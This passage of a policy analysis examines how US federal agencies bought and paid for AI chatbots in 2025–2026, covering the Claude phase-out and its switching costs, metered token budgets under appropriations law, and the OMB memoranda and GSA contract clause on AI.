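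Tillipman also wants limits on pilots, so that an agency can end a trial without disrupting its work. The per-agency price instead encouraged agency-wide rollouts. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gave Claude to its whole workforce in December 2025, four months after the offer began, and would have saved no money by starting with 500 people. However, limiting a pilot leaves other employees without a useful tool. A sensible compromise might be to let everyone chat with the model but require approval before anyone builds a system on it.

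Her remaining proposals are that agencies track their dependence and that GSA require companies joining OneGov to disclose later terms in a uniform way. The published terms gave little detail. Carahsoft announced a per-user renewal for Gemini, described ChatGPT prices in tiers by number of users, and gave only an end date for Claude. These terms were not much help, because OpenAI switched to charging for tokens and Google extended its 47-cent offer. From disclosure without a binding commitment, agencies would have learned what the sellers planned in 2025 but little about what they would actually pay.

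GSA replies that agencies wanted to try AI before starting a lengthy acquisition. This is a good argument, because an agency that has never used a chatbot can't predict how many employees will use it, which tasks it will handle well or how many tokens the agency will need. A long contract based on guesses could easily be a bad one. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, told FedScoop in December 2025 that he expected sellers to come to the renewal talks with figures on usage and on their own costs.

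The renewals went better for the buyers than Tillipman's warning implied. OpenAI offered a 50 percent discount and Anthropic 40 percent, both for more than two years and with no minimum purchase. GSA, negotiating for all agencies, evidently still had some leverage, and agencies could cite Gemini, Grok and Perplexity as nearly free alternatives. But the cost figures Barbaccia hoped for are not public, and even half price is a very large increase for an agency used to paying a dollar.

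The renewals don't yet provide much evidence for either side. Tillipman is concerned about agencies that can't leave, and leaving is unusually easy through the winter of 2026. It will be harder in late 2028, when OpenAI's discount ends and agencies may have spent two years building on its models.

### What happened when agencies had to stop using Claude

Many agencies had to switch AI providers at once in early 2026, which gives some direct evidence of how hard switching is. On February 27 President Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products, after the company refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or to guide autonomous weapons. He allowed six months for the phase-out, but several agencies moved within days.

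| Agency | What it used Claude for | What it did | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Coding by about 100 engineers | Moved to OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini, and tested Grok | About a week |
| State | StateChat, an internal chatbot with thousands of users | Switched the model to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | Days, plus a few more for custom assistants |
| HHS | Accounts for staff across the department | Shut off access and pointed staff to ChatGPT and Gemini | Hours to a few days |
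| FDA, part of HHS | Elsa, an internal tool for reviewers and other staff | Made Gemini the main model | Under three months |
| Office of Personnel Management | Drafting and summarizing, still in a test environment | Stopped | Almost at once |
| NASA | One pilot chatbot and one planned chatbot | Said it would meet the six-month deadline | Not reported |

Treasury had the easiest time switching. FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* quotes a department spokesman as saying that the engineers' move had "proceeded easily". He had an incentive to say so, since the Treasury secretary had publicly announced the break with Anthropic. But the claim is plausible, because programmers keep their code in their own files, which a different assistant can read.

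The State Department's experience shows the advantage of putting an agency's own software between its staff and the model. The department had designed its chatbot, StateChat, to run on several models, so its engineers could replace Claude while employees kept using StateChat. By March 3, *US state department switches to OpenAI, phasing out Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Free Malaysia Today, had described the department's memo about the change. Employees who had built custom assistants on Claude had until March 6 to move them.

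The State Department's quick switch lowered quality somewhat, which a count of the days it took does not capture. According to Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026), the new model's information ran only to May 2024, while the training data for Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran to June 2025. A department that deals with foreign governments therefore lost about a year of background knowledge.

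HHS moved even faster and did more damage. Less than an hour after Trump's post, its deputy chief AI officer told AI leaders that Claude Enterprise would be shut off. Thousands of employees had a few hours to save their chats and coding projects, an unnamed HHS leader said in The Hill's *Nobody really knows* (2026). The leader conceded that equivalent tools existed but said people had lost a great deal of work, and that a gradual phase-out would have been only "annoying". Most of the harm at HHS therefore seems to have come from the lack of notice, and exporting everyone's files would have prevented much of it.

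The FDA had more time with Elsa, which it had launched in June 2025. Chew and Yang (2026) report in *FDA's Elsa AI Switches From Claude To Gemini* that Elsa first ran on Claude in Amazon's government cloud. Gemini was already available inside Elsa when the order came. The FDA kept both models running at first and used a banner on an internal site to encourage staff to start exploring Gemini. In May 2026 it launched Elsa 4.0, which runs in Google's cloud. The change of model therefore took at most about three months, though the agency has not said when it finished.

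An FDA employee who spoke to NOTUS before the change expected it to "wipe out 18 months of efforts". That was probably too pessimistic, since people who have learned to prompt Claude well can mostly use the same skill with Gemini. The employee also objected that Gemini was worse at analyzing complex scientific reports. If so, the agency had a good reason to prefer Claude, and it would be a mistake to call that preference lock-in.

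Elsa will be harder to switch to another model next time. With version 4.0, the FDA began connecting it to a new data platform that combines more than 40 older sources and systems, so that staff can query the agency's records without uploading documents. Staff can also build custom agents. These features are useful, but they give the FDA more to rebuild and retest if it changes models again.

No agency has published what the switch cost. The HHS leader said it "wasted taxpayer dollars" without giving a figure. Lawyers quoted by The Hill expected further bills from contractors, who might have to replace a subcontractor that used Claude and could ask the government to pay. Most of the cost at civilian agencies was probably staff time, which isn't invoiced. If 5,000 HHS employees each lost half a day, for example, the lost time would cost about $1.4 million at $70 an hour.

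Agencies also had trouble finding out where they used Claude. FedScoop reviewed the 2025 AI inventories of 20 agencies and found Anthropic's products in roughly half, but Treasury's inventory did not mention Claude, despite its 100 engineers. The Department of Veterans Affairs used Claude through another company, Andesite AI, which ran it on Amazon's cloud. HHS had already shut off staff access when it told its divisions' chief information officers to start working out their dependencies. The best argument for Tillipman's tracking proposal is that an agency can't plan an exit, or convince a seller that it might leave, if it doesn't know what would stop working.

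Switching was easier than usual in this episode because agencies had approved alternatives at almost no charge and a presidential order overrode the usual internal objections, but harder because they had far less notice than a normal expiry gives. The hardest cases were never fully tested. On March 26, less than a month into the six-month phase-out, a federal court in California issued a *Preliminary Injunction Order* that barred the agencies Anthropic had sued from enforcing the directive. GSA (2026) then restored Anthropic's products to their earlier status. The experience of civilian agencies suggests that an agency can replace a chatbot in days and an internal tool in weeks or months, but it provides little evidence about classified systems or agents that carry out a whole process.

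### HHS's sole-source notice

By October 2026 HHS was using Claude again. On October 19, twelve days before the one-dollar offer ended, the department announced that it intended to make an award to Anthropic without competition. FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026) describes it as a limited award to continue the service while HHS prepared a competition.

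HHS argued that only Claude could meet its needs, which it listed as chat, drafting, summarization, data analysis, access to applications and administrative controls. The department reasoned that Claude belongs to Anthropic and that "the requirement is continuity of the existing Claude deployment". This argument is close to circular, because any agency could justify any renewal by defining its need as continued use of what it already has.

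The competition rules are supposed to prevent that, and an agency normally has to consider any rival that responds to its notice. The law does allow switching costs to justify skipping competition in some cases, chiefly follow-on contracts for major systems or highly specialized equipment, where a new supplier would mean substantial duplicated cost or unacceptable delay. An office chatbot doesn't really fit that description. The exception for follow-on Schedule orders probably doesn't help either, because HHS is unlikely to have held a competition for a one-dollar order.

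Tillipman told FedScoop that the notice looked like an admission of dependence. If switching was too costly or painful, she said, HHS had negotiated badly despite many warnings. She also thought the listed services were too general to support a claim that only Claude could provide them. HHS's own conduct supports her on this point, because in March it had shut off Claude and told staff to use ChatGPT and Gemini. It is hard to see why those tools could not draft and summarize in October.

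HHS's best defense of the award is that it was meant to be temporary. Without it or some other order, the department would have cut off its Claude users for the second time in eight months. A short extension is a reasonable way to avoid that, provided the competition follows. But HHS had known for more than a year that the cheap offer would end, and poor planning does not legally justify skipping competition.

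HHS plans to replace the award with a blanket purchase agreement, a standing arrangement for repeat orders, that includes several AI companies. This could reduce lock-in more than any single negotiation, because offices could choose between suppliers whose terms the department had already settled. It would work best if HHS also kept more than one product approved and in use. FedScoop could not establish whether the competition had begun, and HHS and Anthropic did not answer its questions. As of early December, neither the final award to Anthropic nor a result of the competition appears to be public.

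GSA was partly to blame for the timing. After two extensions, GSA and Anthropic announced the replacement offer eight days after HHS's notice, with four days of access left. No agency can run a competition for a large order in four days, so even a department with no strong preference for Claude would have had to choose between renewing it and shutting it off.

Agencies that rely on Gemini now face the same problem. A department that expects to need a large replacement order has about twelve weeks to put it out for competitive bids before the 47-cent offer ends, and it doesn't yet know what Gemini will cost after that.

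## Paying for metered AI from yearly budgets

Under the metered deals, departments have to worry about which part of their budgets the money comes from, which they didn't when ChatGPT cost them a dollar. Agencies began drafting their fiscal year 2027 budgets in the summer and fall of 2025, when the one-dollar offers were new. GSA and OpenAI announced the metered deal only about three weeks before that fiscal year began on October 1, 2026. Few agencies can have asked Congress for the right amount, so most of the money will have to come from funds budgeted for other things.

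Better planning should fix that within a couple of years. The lasting problem is that Congress gives an agency a fixed sum for a fixed period, while a metered bill depends on how many tokens its staff and software use. A federal official who overspends on tokens may have broken the law, whereas a company that does so would have weaker financial results that quarter.

### Limits on amount and time

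Federal budget law is mostly about obligations, which GSA's 2022 guide to ordering cloud services defines as actions that legally bind an agency to spend money, now or later. The main limit is 31 U.S.C. 1341, part of the Antideficiency Act. It bars officials from making or authorizing an obligation larger than the amount available in the appropriation, or committing the government to pay before Congress has appropriated the money, unless another law allows it. Section 1517 applies a similar limit to the portions of an appropriation that OMB releases during the year.

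An agency that breaks these rules must report the violation to the president and Congress. The officials responsible can be suspended or removed, and a knowing and willful violation is a crime, though it is almost never prosecuted.

When an agency buys an ordinary license, it commits to the whole price at signing, so its staff check the funds once. With metered AI, every question adds to the bill, and an analyst can upload a 400-page report to Claude without asking a contracting officer first. The order therefore has to limit the total in advance. An order without a limit is risky even if usage is low, because GAO has long objected to open-ended promises to pay, such as unlimited indemnities.

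The "bona fide needs" rule also requires an agency to use a year's appropriation only for the genuine needs of that year. The need for a continuing ("severable") service, such as chat access, normally arises when the agency receives the service. Tokens used in September therefore belong to one fiscal year and those used in October to the next. A single job with one finished result, such as a study, normally belongs to the year in which the agency orders it.

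Congress has relaxed this rule for severable services. Under 41 U.S.C. 3902, a civilian agency may use one year's money for a contract of up to twelve months that runs into the next fiscal year, and the Defense Department has a similar power. An agency could place a twelve-month order in July 2027 with fiscal 2027 money and keep using the service until the following summer, but it couldn't use leftover money in September to buy three years' worth of tokens.

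Under the reasoning in a 2024 GAO decision about Navy travel, an agency that underestimates its September token bill can't make up the difference with October's new money. Navy officials had approved 178 travel orders for fiscal 2023 and then increased them in fiscal 2024. GAO decided that the extra costs belonged to the 2023 appropriation because the travel had taken place that year. If too little money remained in that appropriation, the Navy had to report an Antideficiency Act violation.

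### Stopgap funding, shutdowns and defense accounts

Congress rarely passes all its spending bills by October 1. It usually passes a continuing resolution instead, a stopgap law that funds agencies at roughly the previous year's rate and generally forbids new activities. A seven-week resolution typically gives an agency about an eighth of a year's money, which may not cover a full-year AI order placed in October.

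Limiting spending to the previous year's rate is also a problem for a product that cost a dollar that year. But the limit usually applies to a whole account rather than to each purchase within it, so an agency can pay for tokens by spending less on something else. Whether a million-dollar order counts as a new activity when the agency had the same chatbot for a dollar probably depends on the wording of the continuing resolution.

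If Congress passes no funding, agencies without money must stop work, except for tasks such as protecting life and property. The shutdown that began on October 1, 2025 lasted 43 days. An AI order that is already funded can in principle continue through a shutdown, but the agency can't add money from an appropriation Congress hasn't passed. Automated work is a particular risk because an AI agent that processes forms overnight could keep using tokens while the employee who monitors the bill is on furlough. Agencies should decide beforehand which jobs to stop.

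Some agencies ask Congress for money that lasts longer than a year. GSA's *Summary of the FY 2027 Request* asks for $3 million of the agency's operating budget to last two years, partly so that GSA can keep disposing of property during "prolonged continuing resolutions". The Civilian Board of Contract Appeals, a tribunal within GSA, wants $2 million with no expiry date, partly to maintain its electronic docketing system. An agency with a large and erratic AI bill could make a similar request, but Congress has a reason to refuse, since yearly money forces agencies to justify their spending each year.

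The Defense Department also has to pay for different kinds of work from separate accounts. Money for operation and maintenance, which covers everyday running costs, normally lasts one year, while research and development money lasts two. Staff officers who summarize reports with a chatbot would normally use operations money, and engineers testing whether the same model can plan supply routes would use research money. If the test succeeds and planners start using the tool every day, the cost moves to the operations account, whose managers may not have budgeted for it.

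Charging the wrong account breaks the rule that agencies must spend money for the purpose Congress gave it. It also violates the Antideficiency Act if the right account doesn't have enough money to correct the charge. Since fiscal 2021, Congress has let a few software programs pay for development and upkeep from a single budget line, so they don't have to switch accounts between the two, but ordinary office use of AI probably isn't covered.

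### Contract terms that limit the bill

GSA dealt with metered billing for cloud computing years before OneGov. Its 2020 draft would have allowed metered orders only with money that never expired or had more than a year left, according to Washington Technology's *What the consumption-based cloud model means to you* (2020). It would also have capped increases at half the quantity first ordered. Some in the industry worried that agencies with only one-year money would lose access to important cloud services.

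GSA's 2022 guide offers a more flexible method, the "requirements task order". The order covers whatever the agency needs during a set period. It is divided into optional line items, and the agency commits money to an item only when it activates that item. GSA concedes in the guide that this is "not as fluid as private sector practices". GSA (2026) has since approved changes to its acquisition regulation, so contracting officers should check whether the clause behind this method still applies in its 2022 form.

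Models that agencies reach over the internet are a cloud service too, so most of the guide's advice fits them. The main options are:

| Device | How it works | Who carries the risk | If the money runs out in mid-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded ceiling | The agency sets a maximum and pays for actual use up to it | The seller, for any use beyond the ceiling; the agency, for an interruption | Service stops unless the contracting officer adds money |
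| Incremental funding | The agency activates one line item at a time, such as three months of use | The agency, which may lack money for the next item | Service stops when the current item runs out |
| Prepaid credits | The agency pays first and draws down a balance | The agency, which may lose unused credits | Service stops until the agency buys more |
| Fixed-price block | The agency pays a set price for a set quantity or period | The agency if it uses too little; the seller if use within the period is unlimited | The agency buys another block or stops |
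| Alerts and cut-offs | Software sends warnings and blocks use at a limit | The agency, unless the contract also has a ceiling | A cut-off stops use at once; with only an alert, the bill keeps growing |

The funded ceiling is the best starting point for most agencies, and GSA suggests setting one for each line item. The closest traditional contract is "time and materials", under which the government pays for hours worked. But the FAR discusses this type only for labor, so an agency using it for computing has to rely on the principle that the FAR permits what it doesn't forbid.

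If the order's ceiling is too low, the contracting officer may struggle to raise it later, because a large increase can change the scope of the order. If it is too high, it ties up money the agency could have used elsewhere. The agency can release the excess during the fiscal year, but after September 30 it can't spend expired one-year money on anything new.

Incremental funding ties up less money. It also fits another 2024 decision, on research agreements at the National Institutes of Health, in which GAO found that an agency generally may not record an obligation when its liability depends on a condition the government controls. This clearly applies to an optional line item that the agency is free to leave inactive. However, someone has to activate each item on time.

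Prepaid credits are common in the private sector but awkward in government, because 31 U.S.C. 3324 generally forbids paying for a service before receiving it. GSA's guide allows agencies to reserve computing capacity at a discount only if they pay afterwards. The reservation also may not outlast the order's period of performance, so a one-year order can't include a three-year reservation. Credits aren't always unlawful, because Congress has made exceptions for some commercial purchases, but an agency should know which exception it is using.

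The old per-user subscriptions were effectively a fixed-price block. If an employee used ChatGPT all day, OpenAI bore the cost. Metering moves the risk of heavy use to the agency, which works well when most accounts are idle but badly when use is growing quickly. GSA suggests a blend of contract types for an agency that knows its baseline use well. The agency could pay a fixed price for steady use and a metered price for surges.

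Spending alerts only help if somebody acts on them. GSA's guide tells agencies to decide before the award who will watch the rate of spending, who will compare invoices with usage, and who may start new services or shut down idle ones. For labor contracts, the standard time-and-materials clause has traditionally required the contractor to warn the agency when it expects total charges to pass 85 percent of the ceiling within the next 30 days. An agency could ask an AI company for the same notice. It should also ask the company to cut off service when the money runs out, since a seller that keeps the service running may later expect payment, which raises the voluntary-services problem.

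### A worked budget for 10,000 users

Suppose a civilian agency with 10,000 users starts a metered order on October 1, 2026, and a large model costs $5 per million input tokens, which the model reads, and $25 per million output tokens, which it writes. These prices are assumptions, because GSA lists the discounts but no prices per token. A 50 percent discount lowers the prices to $2.50 and $12.50.

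Most of the staff, 9,500 people, ask about ten questions each working day. The other 500 write software or work through long documents. Their monthly costs are:

- ordinary user: 0.6 million input tokens × $2.50 + 0.12 million output tokens × $12.50 = $3
- heavy user: 40 million input tokens × $2.50 + 4 million output tokens × $12.50 = $150

The ordinary users cost $28,500 a month and the heavy users $75,000, so the agency's bill is $103,500 a month, or about $1.24 million a year. That is well below the $1.91 million that 10,000 subscriptions would have cost at the old price of $191. But the heavy users, who make up 5 percent of all users, account for 72 percent of the bill.

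The agency sets a ceiling of $1.5 million, about a fifth above its forecast. On February 1, the heavy users get agents that carry out long tasks by themselves. Suppose their token use rises fivefold, because an agent sends much of its working material back to the model at every step.

| Month | Bill | Total for the year so far |
|---|---|---|
| October to January | $103,500 a month | $414,000 |
| February | $403,500 | $817,500 |
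| March | $403,500 | $1,221,000 |
| April | $403,500 | $1,624,500 |

The agency reaches its ceiling around April 21, with more than five months of the fiscal year left. It would need another $2.14 million to continue until September 30. If it has no cut-off and notices only when the April invoice arrives, it will have used $124,500 worth of tokens beyond the ceiling. A warning at 85 percent of the ceiling, like those used for labor contracts, would have come in early March.

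The agency can't count on a nearly free substitute either, because the current offers for Gemini, Grok and Perplexity will have ended by then.

The outcome depends heavily on what the agency does in February:

| Case | Monthly bill from February | Ceiling reached | Full-year cost without a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | $103,500 | Never; $258,000 left over | $1.24 million |
| Agents, 50% discount | $403,500 | April 21 | $3.64 million |
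| Agents, 40% discount | $484,200 | April 3 | $4.37 million |
| Agents, no discount | $807,000 | February 24 | $7.28 million |
| Added agent work on a model at a fifth of the price | $163,500 | August 20 | $1.72 million |
| All heavy users' work on the cheaper model | $103,500 | Never; $258,000 left over | $1.24 million |
| Agents, with a cap of $200 a month per heavy user | $128,500 | Never; $58,000 left over | $1.44 million |

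With the 50 percent discount, spending reaches the ceiling only eight weeks later than it would at list prices. Choosing a cheaper model makes much more difference, provided it can do the work. If the cheaper model fails more often, repeated attempts will use up some of the saving.

The cap keeps the agency within its budget, but a heavy user who wants $750 worth of tokens a month would reach the $200 limit on about the 8th. That could be a false economy, because if an hour of staff time costs $70, the agent pays for itself by saving eleven hours a month. But the agency still pays the same salaries, so the saved hours don't produce cash for tokens. A better policy might be a low default cap that managers can raise for people who show that the work is worth it.

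These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. Many providers charge less for text that a model has recently processed, which could lower an agent's bill considerably. The total could also be higher, because only 500 people in the example have agents, and a fivefold rise could easily be too low for someone who runs several agents all day.

### Evidence on unpredictable bills

There is decent evidence that token bills are hard to predict, but much of it comes from analysts rather than financial records. Wilkinson reported in October 2026 that the research firm Gartner blames sellers for being unclear about how they calculate and bill token use. Tracy Woo of Forrester, another research firm, wrote that a few "power users" can account for a disproportionate share of costs. Both firms sell advice on technology spending, so they have some incentive to stress the problem.

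GSA's chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, said in May 2026 that federal employees' use of AI also varied widely in the agency's own data, according to MeriTalk's *GSA Weighs Cost Model for USAi Platform in 2027* (2026). He concluded that agencies should pay for consumption, because flat-rate licenses waste money on people who barely use them. But he also wanted central control over API use, which "can get out of hand real quick".

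Whitman's two points are compatible. Metering probably lowers the bill for an agency with mostly occasional users, but makes the bill harder to forecast for one with many programmers or agents. No federal agency appears to have publicly reported overrunning a token budget yet, but the metered OneGov deals only began in October 2026, and in the example above the problem doesn't appear until spring.

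### How USAi went from free to metered

GSA has changed its own AI service in the same direction. It launched USAi on August 14, 2025, as a free, secure place for agencies to test AI, according to PYMNTS's *Washington Opens AI Sandbox for Federal Agencies*. Employees could try models from several companies in a chat interface. Agencies could connect their own software through an API and track their use in a management console.

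GSA paid for USAi from the Federal Citizen Services Fund, which receives money from Congress and payments from other agencies. By April 2026, 15 agencies were using USAi and others were on a waiting list, according to GSA budget documents cited in Nextgov/FCW's *GSA to require agencies to pay for USAi* (2026). GSA planned to start charging agencies in fiscal 2027 so that it could meet growing demand without relying only on appropriations.

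Whitman said the free period was meant to show what an agency gains by giving everyone a chatbot, which nobody in government knew. It would also help GSA work out how many staff it needed to support the service. Agencies kept joining, and in June a GSA official said that over 25 were taking part and that GSA planned to add 60 more by the end of 2026, MeriTalk reported.

On September 1, 2026, a month before the new fiscal year, GSA changed the price of USAi listed on its website to a "platform fee plus passthrough usage costs". Agencies would pay GSA for running the platform and cover what the AI companies charged for the agencies' use. GSA gave no figures when asked (Will, 2026, *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*). According to USAi's own site in mid-October, the free trial had ended and GSA was still setting the rates. GSA's price list of November 25 still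 included no amount.

GSA argues that USAi is worth paying for because it saves each agency from doing the same work. Ryan Palmer, GSA's architecture lead for AI, said it spares them months of security approvals and trials (Bracken, 2026, *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?*). He called this "boring work" and said GSA still aimed to pass on OneGov savings. The fee could easily be worth paying for a small agency with no AI engineers. A large department that already has its own approved tools would get less for the fee, unless it wants to compare several companies' models in one place.

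The platform could also help agencies control their bills, because its console shows their use of different companies' models in one place. But agencies don't know the platform's fee, so they can't judge whether that benefit is worth it.

Charging agencies for USAi may make GSA's own budget easier to manage. GSA's technology arm already runs some services through a revolving fund, which can keep the payments it receives and spend them in later years. If GSA moves USAi into such a fund, it will be able to carry those payments past September 30, when the fiscal year ends. GAO notes that agencies buying from a revolving fund must still follow the ordinary limits on their own appropriations. Agencies paying from yearly budgets would therefore still face the September 30 deadline.

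## The OMB memoranda and GSA's contract clause for AI

Agencies must also follow rules specific to AI. Most come from OMB and bind agencies but not companies. On April 3, 2025, four months before the first one-dollar deal, OMB issued one memorandum on using AI (M-25-21) and another on buying it (M-25-22). It added a third, on political bias, in December 2025. GSA has since written a contract clause that puts obligations on sellers.

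### Using a model: M-25-21

The strictest rules in OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) apply to "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the model's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on:

- the civil rights, civil liberties or privacy of a person or organization
- their access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs
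- their access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including classified information

OMB presumes that 15 kinds of AI use are high-impact, such as diagnosing patients, deciding who gets benefits, identifying criminal suspects, and hiring or firing federal employees. An official who thinks one of these uses falls outside the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary. A use can be high-impact even if a person makes the final decision.

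Whether AI counts as high-impact depends on how it is used. Using ChatGPT to summarize a report isn't high-impact, but relying on it to rank job applicants probably is. When an agency buys a chatbot for its whole staff, any employee can therefore start a high-impact use without telling anyone. The rules work only if the agency finds out about such uses, and its AI inventory may be incomplete, as Treasury's was when it missed 100 engineers who were coding with Claude.

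Before starting a high-impact use, an agency must test the system and complete an impact assessment. The assessment covers the purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, the costs, and the effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone at the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. Afterwards the agency must monitor the system, train its operators and keep suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, it must also take feedback from the public and give people a human review and a chance to appeal.

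An agency that buys ChatGPT can't inspect the underlying model. OMB lets the agency test the model by asking it questions and studying the answers, or by giving the company test data and getting the results back. The second method is weaker because the company could train its model on the test data.

Agencies had until about December 29, 2025 (270 days) to write a policy on generative AI and until April 3, 2026 (365 days) to document the minimum practices for high-impact uses. They must safely stop any high-impact use that doesn't comply. ChatGPT went on sale to agencies for a dollar nearly eight months before the April deadline.

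Pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them and they are limited in scale and duration. A one-year rollout to a whole department would be hard to describe as limited, even though GSA presented the cheap deals as a chance to try AI.

The chief AI officer can also waive any of the minimum practices for a particular system and may not delegate this power. To grant a waiver, the officer must determine in writing that the practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary, and the officer must recertify it every year. These are decent safeguards, but OMB also expects the same officer to promote AI within the agency, which creates some incentive to grant waivers generously.

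### Buying a model: M-25-22

OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) combines requirements with advice. Agencies must test proposed products "to the greatest extent practicable" before choosing one. Where applicable, their contracts must also cover privacy, data ownership, regular testing after the award and protection against vendor lock-in. That protection can include help moving to another supplier, portable data and models, and transparent licensing and pricing.

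Agencies must also have a process for protecting their data, and their contract terms must follow it. Under that process, contracts should permanently bar a company from training commercial models on an agency's nonpublic inputs or the resulting outputs without its explicit consent. OpenAI already promised this to business customers, but a company can change its own policy more easily than a contract term.

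The rules on competition are less strict. OMB advises agencies to research the market thoroughly and consider newcomers. It also suggests favoring sellers that charge uniform, public prices and don't tie products together, require minimum spending or offer exclusive discounts. OneGov deals meet only some of these criteria. The metered deals have no minimum spend but no public token prices either, and Microsoft tied its free Copilot to its most expensive license.

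OMB's policy is to maximize the use of AI products developed and produced in the United States, consistent with applicable law, but it doesn't ban foreign ones.

### The December 2025 memorandum on unbiased AI

OMB's third memorandum, M-26-04, carries out President Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI". Under the order, agencies may buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. OMB tells agencies to judge this largely from material the company supplies, such as its acceptable use policy, a "model card" describing the model and its limits, and guidance for users. The company must also give users a way to report bad answers. OMB advises agencies not to demand sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds.

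This is practical, because few agencies have staff who could test a model for political bias, and there is no agreed test for it. But a company is unlikely to volunteer evidence that its own product is biased. M-25-22 has stricter rules on evidence. For independent evaluations, an agency must use data it has defined itself, and the company should not have access to it.

### Exemptions

Neither April memorandum covers AI used as a component of a national security system. By statute, these are systems that handle classified information or serve intelligence, cryptography, military command or weapons. Other systems critical to military missions count too, but routine administrative ones such as payroll do not.

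The Defense Department is therefore only partly exempt. M-25-21 applies if one of its offices screens job applicants with a chatbot on an ordinary network, but the department's own policies govern instead if a military unit uses the same model to select targets on a classified network. Intelligence agencies are exempt from all of M-25-22 and from the high-impact rules in M-25-21.

M-25-22 also exempts most research, any AI that a contractor happens to use while doing other work, and common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as a word processor that corrects spelling. But OMB explains that word processing software used mainly for its AI is probably covered. Agencies order Microsoft's Copilot for its AI, so it is probably covered too, although Microsoft could try to claim the exemption because Copilot works inside Word.

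### Whether the rules reach a one-dollar order

M-25-21 applies to a one-dollar chatbot from the first day, because it covers all AI an agency uses, regardless of the contract or price.

M-25-22 applies more narrowly, to contracts awarded under a solicitation issued on or after September 30, 2025, 180 days after the memorandum. It also applies when an agency exercises an option after that date to renew or extend an existing contract.

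A contract modification meets neither condition. GSA added the one-dollar prices for ChatGPT and Claude to Carahsoft's contract in August 2025, before the effective date, but under this wording a modification in November would not have been covered either.

Although an agency's own order might count as a new contract, an official spending one dollar can pick a contractor without a solicitation, which is a request for offers or quotes. M-25-22 therefore seems not to cover even a one-dollar order placed in the summer of 2026, so the low price also took these purchases outside most of the AI buying rules.

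M-25-22 probably doesn't apply to GSA's extensions of the Claude and Gemini offers, because the extensions look like changes to a price list rather than exercised options. It would apply if GSA exercised an option to renew Carahsoft's whole Schedule contract.

| Order | M-25-21 | M-25-22 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for $1, August 2025 | Applies | Does not apply |
| ChatGPT for $1, June 2026, under the same contract | Applies | Probably does not apply |
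| Perplexity for 25 cents, under its own contract of November 2025 | Applies | Unclear, because the Schedule's standing solicitation is much older |
| Claude at metered prices, $100,000 | Applies | Depends on whether the agency requests quotes |
| Claude at metered prices, $1 million | Applies | Probably applies if the agency requests quotes |

A broader reading is possible because OMB's table of deadlines calls for full compliance within 180 days. Neither OMB nor GSA appears to have settled the question publicly. GSA could and should have negotiated the same protections voluntarily in August 2025.

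### GSA's March 2026 draft clause

A standard contract clause can close this gap because GSA can add it to existing contracts. GSA released its draft of clause 552.239-7001 on March 6, 2026, a week after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude.

Under GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the government would own everything its staff put into a model and everything the model produced for them. The seller could not train models on this data or use it to guide sales and marketing. It would have to provide tools for exporting chats and files in open formats, which would make switching to another seller cheaper. It would also have to report a confirmed or suspected security incident within 72 hours, send daily updates until it was resolved, and keep the relevant logs for at least 90 days.

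The draft would have overridden any conflicting commercial terms, including those of a company that had not signed the contract. If Carahsoft sold ChatGPT, for example, it would have been responsible for OpenAI's compliance. *GSA's Proposed AI Clause*, by Letson, Fuentes and colleagues (2026) at the law firm Holland & Knight, warned that AI makers might refuse to change their standard terms.

The draft also prohibited any AI component that a non-US entity had made, developed or controlled. This went much further than OMB's policy. Almost all AI software includes some open-source code from abroad, so hardly any product could have complied with a literal reading.

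The most contentious terms concerned how the government could use a model. The seller had to license it for "any lawful Government purpose", and the model could not refuse a request because of a company's "discretionary policies". GSA added that a company did not have to retrain its model or alter its weights to comply.

Anthropic has probably complied with the contract if Claude declines a request because of its training, but has probably broken it if a separate filter, applying a company policy, blocks a request Claude would have answered. Companies could respond by moving more of their limits into training, where an agency would find them harder to see or adjust.

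Despite the rule, the agency and the seller could agree to revise the license terms for a particular order, so an agency that was happy with Anthropic's restrictions could have kept them.

### How the clause changed

GSA published a revised draft on June 17. The draft allowed the government to use a model only for the purposes of the contract or order, according to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026). It kept the limit on refusals, but also protected sellers' existing intellectual property and exempted them from disclosing source code, weights or trade secrets.

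Companies and trade groups sent more than 75 comments by the August deadline. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, welcomed the narrower license but wanted more time to comply and worried about the burden. The main dispute was over who should be responsible for a model that one company makes and another sells.

Palantir argued that a company that runs a platform can't be responsible for models it doesn't control, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the clause, partly because it thought GSA lacked the authority to make governmentwide rules. Nvidia argued that the publisher of an open model, which anyone can download, may never see government data and can't be responsible for protecting it. Both complaints are reasonable, but accepting both in full would have left the agency with most of the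 risk.

GSA mostly accepted Nvidia's argument. The final clause passes obligations only to subcontractors that handle government data. The company holding the contract remains responsible and must use "best efforts" to vet them. The table compares the three versions, using the two Holland & Knight analyses and Will's (2026) *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
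|---|---|---|---|
| Products covered | All "AI capabilities" | Language models, unless incidental or embedded in a common product | AI that the government buys, including AI-enabled office tools |
| Foreign components | Banned | Allowed if incidental and free of risky foreign control | Foreign-control rules need not be passed down to fully open models or open-source components |
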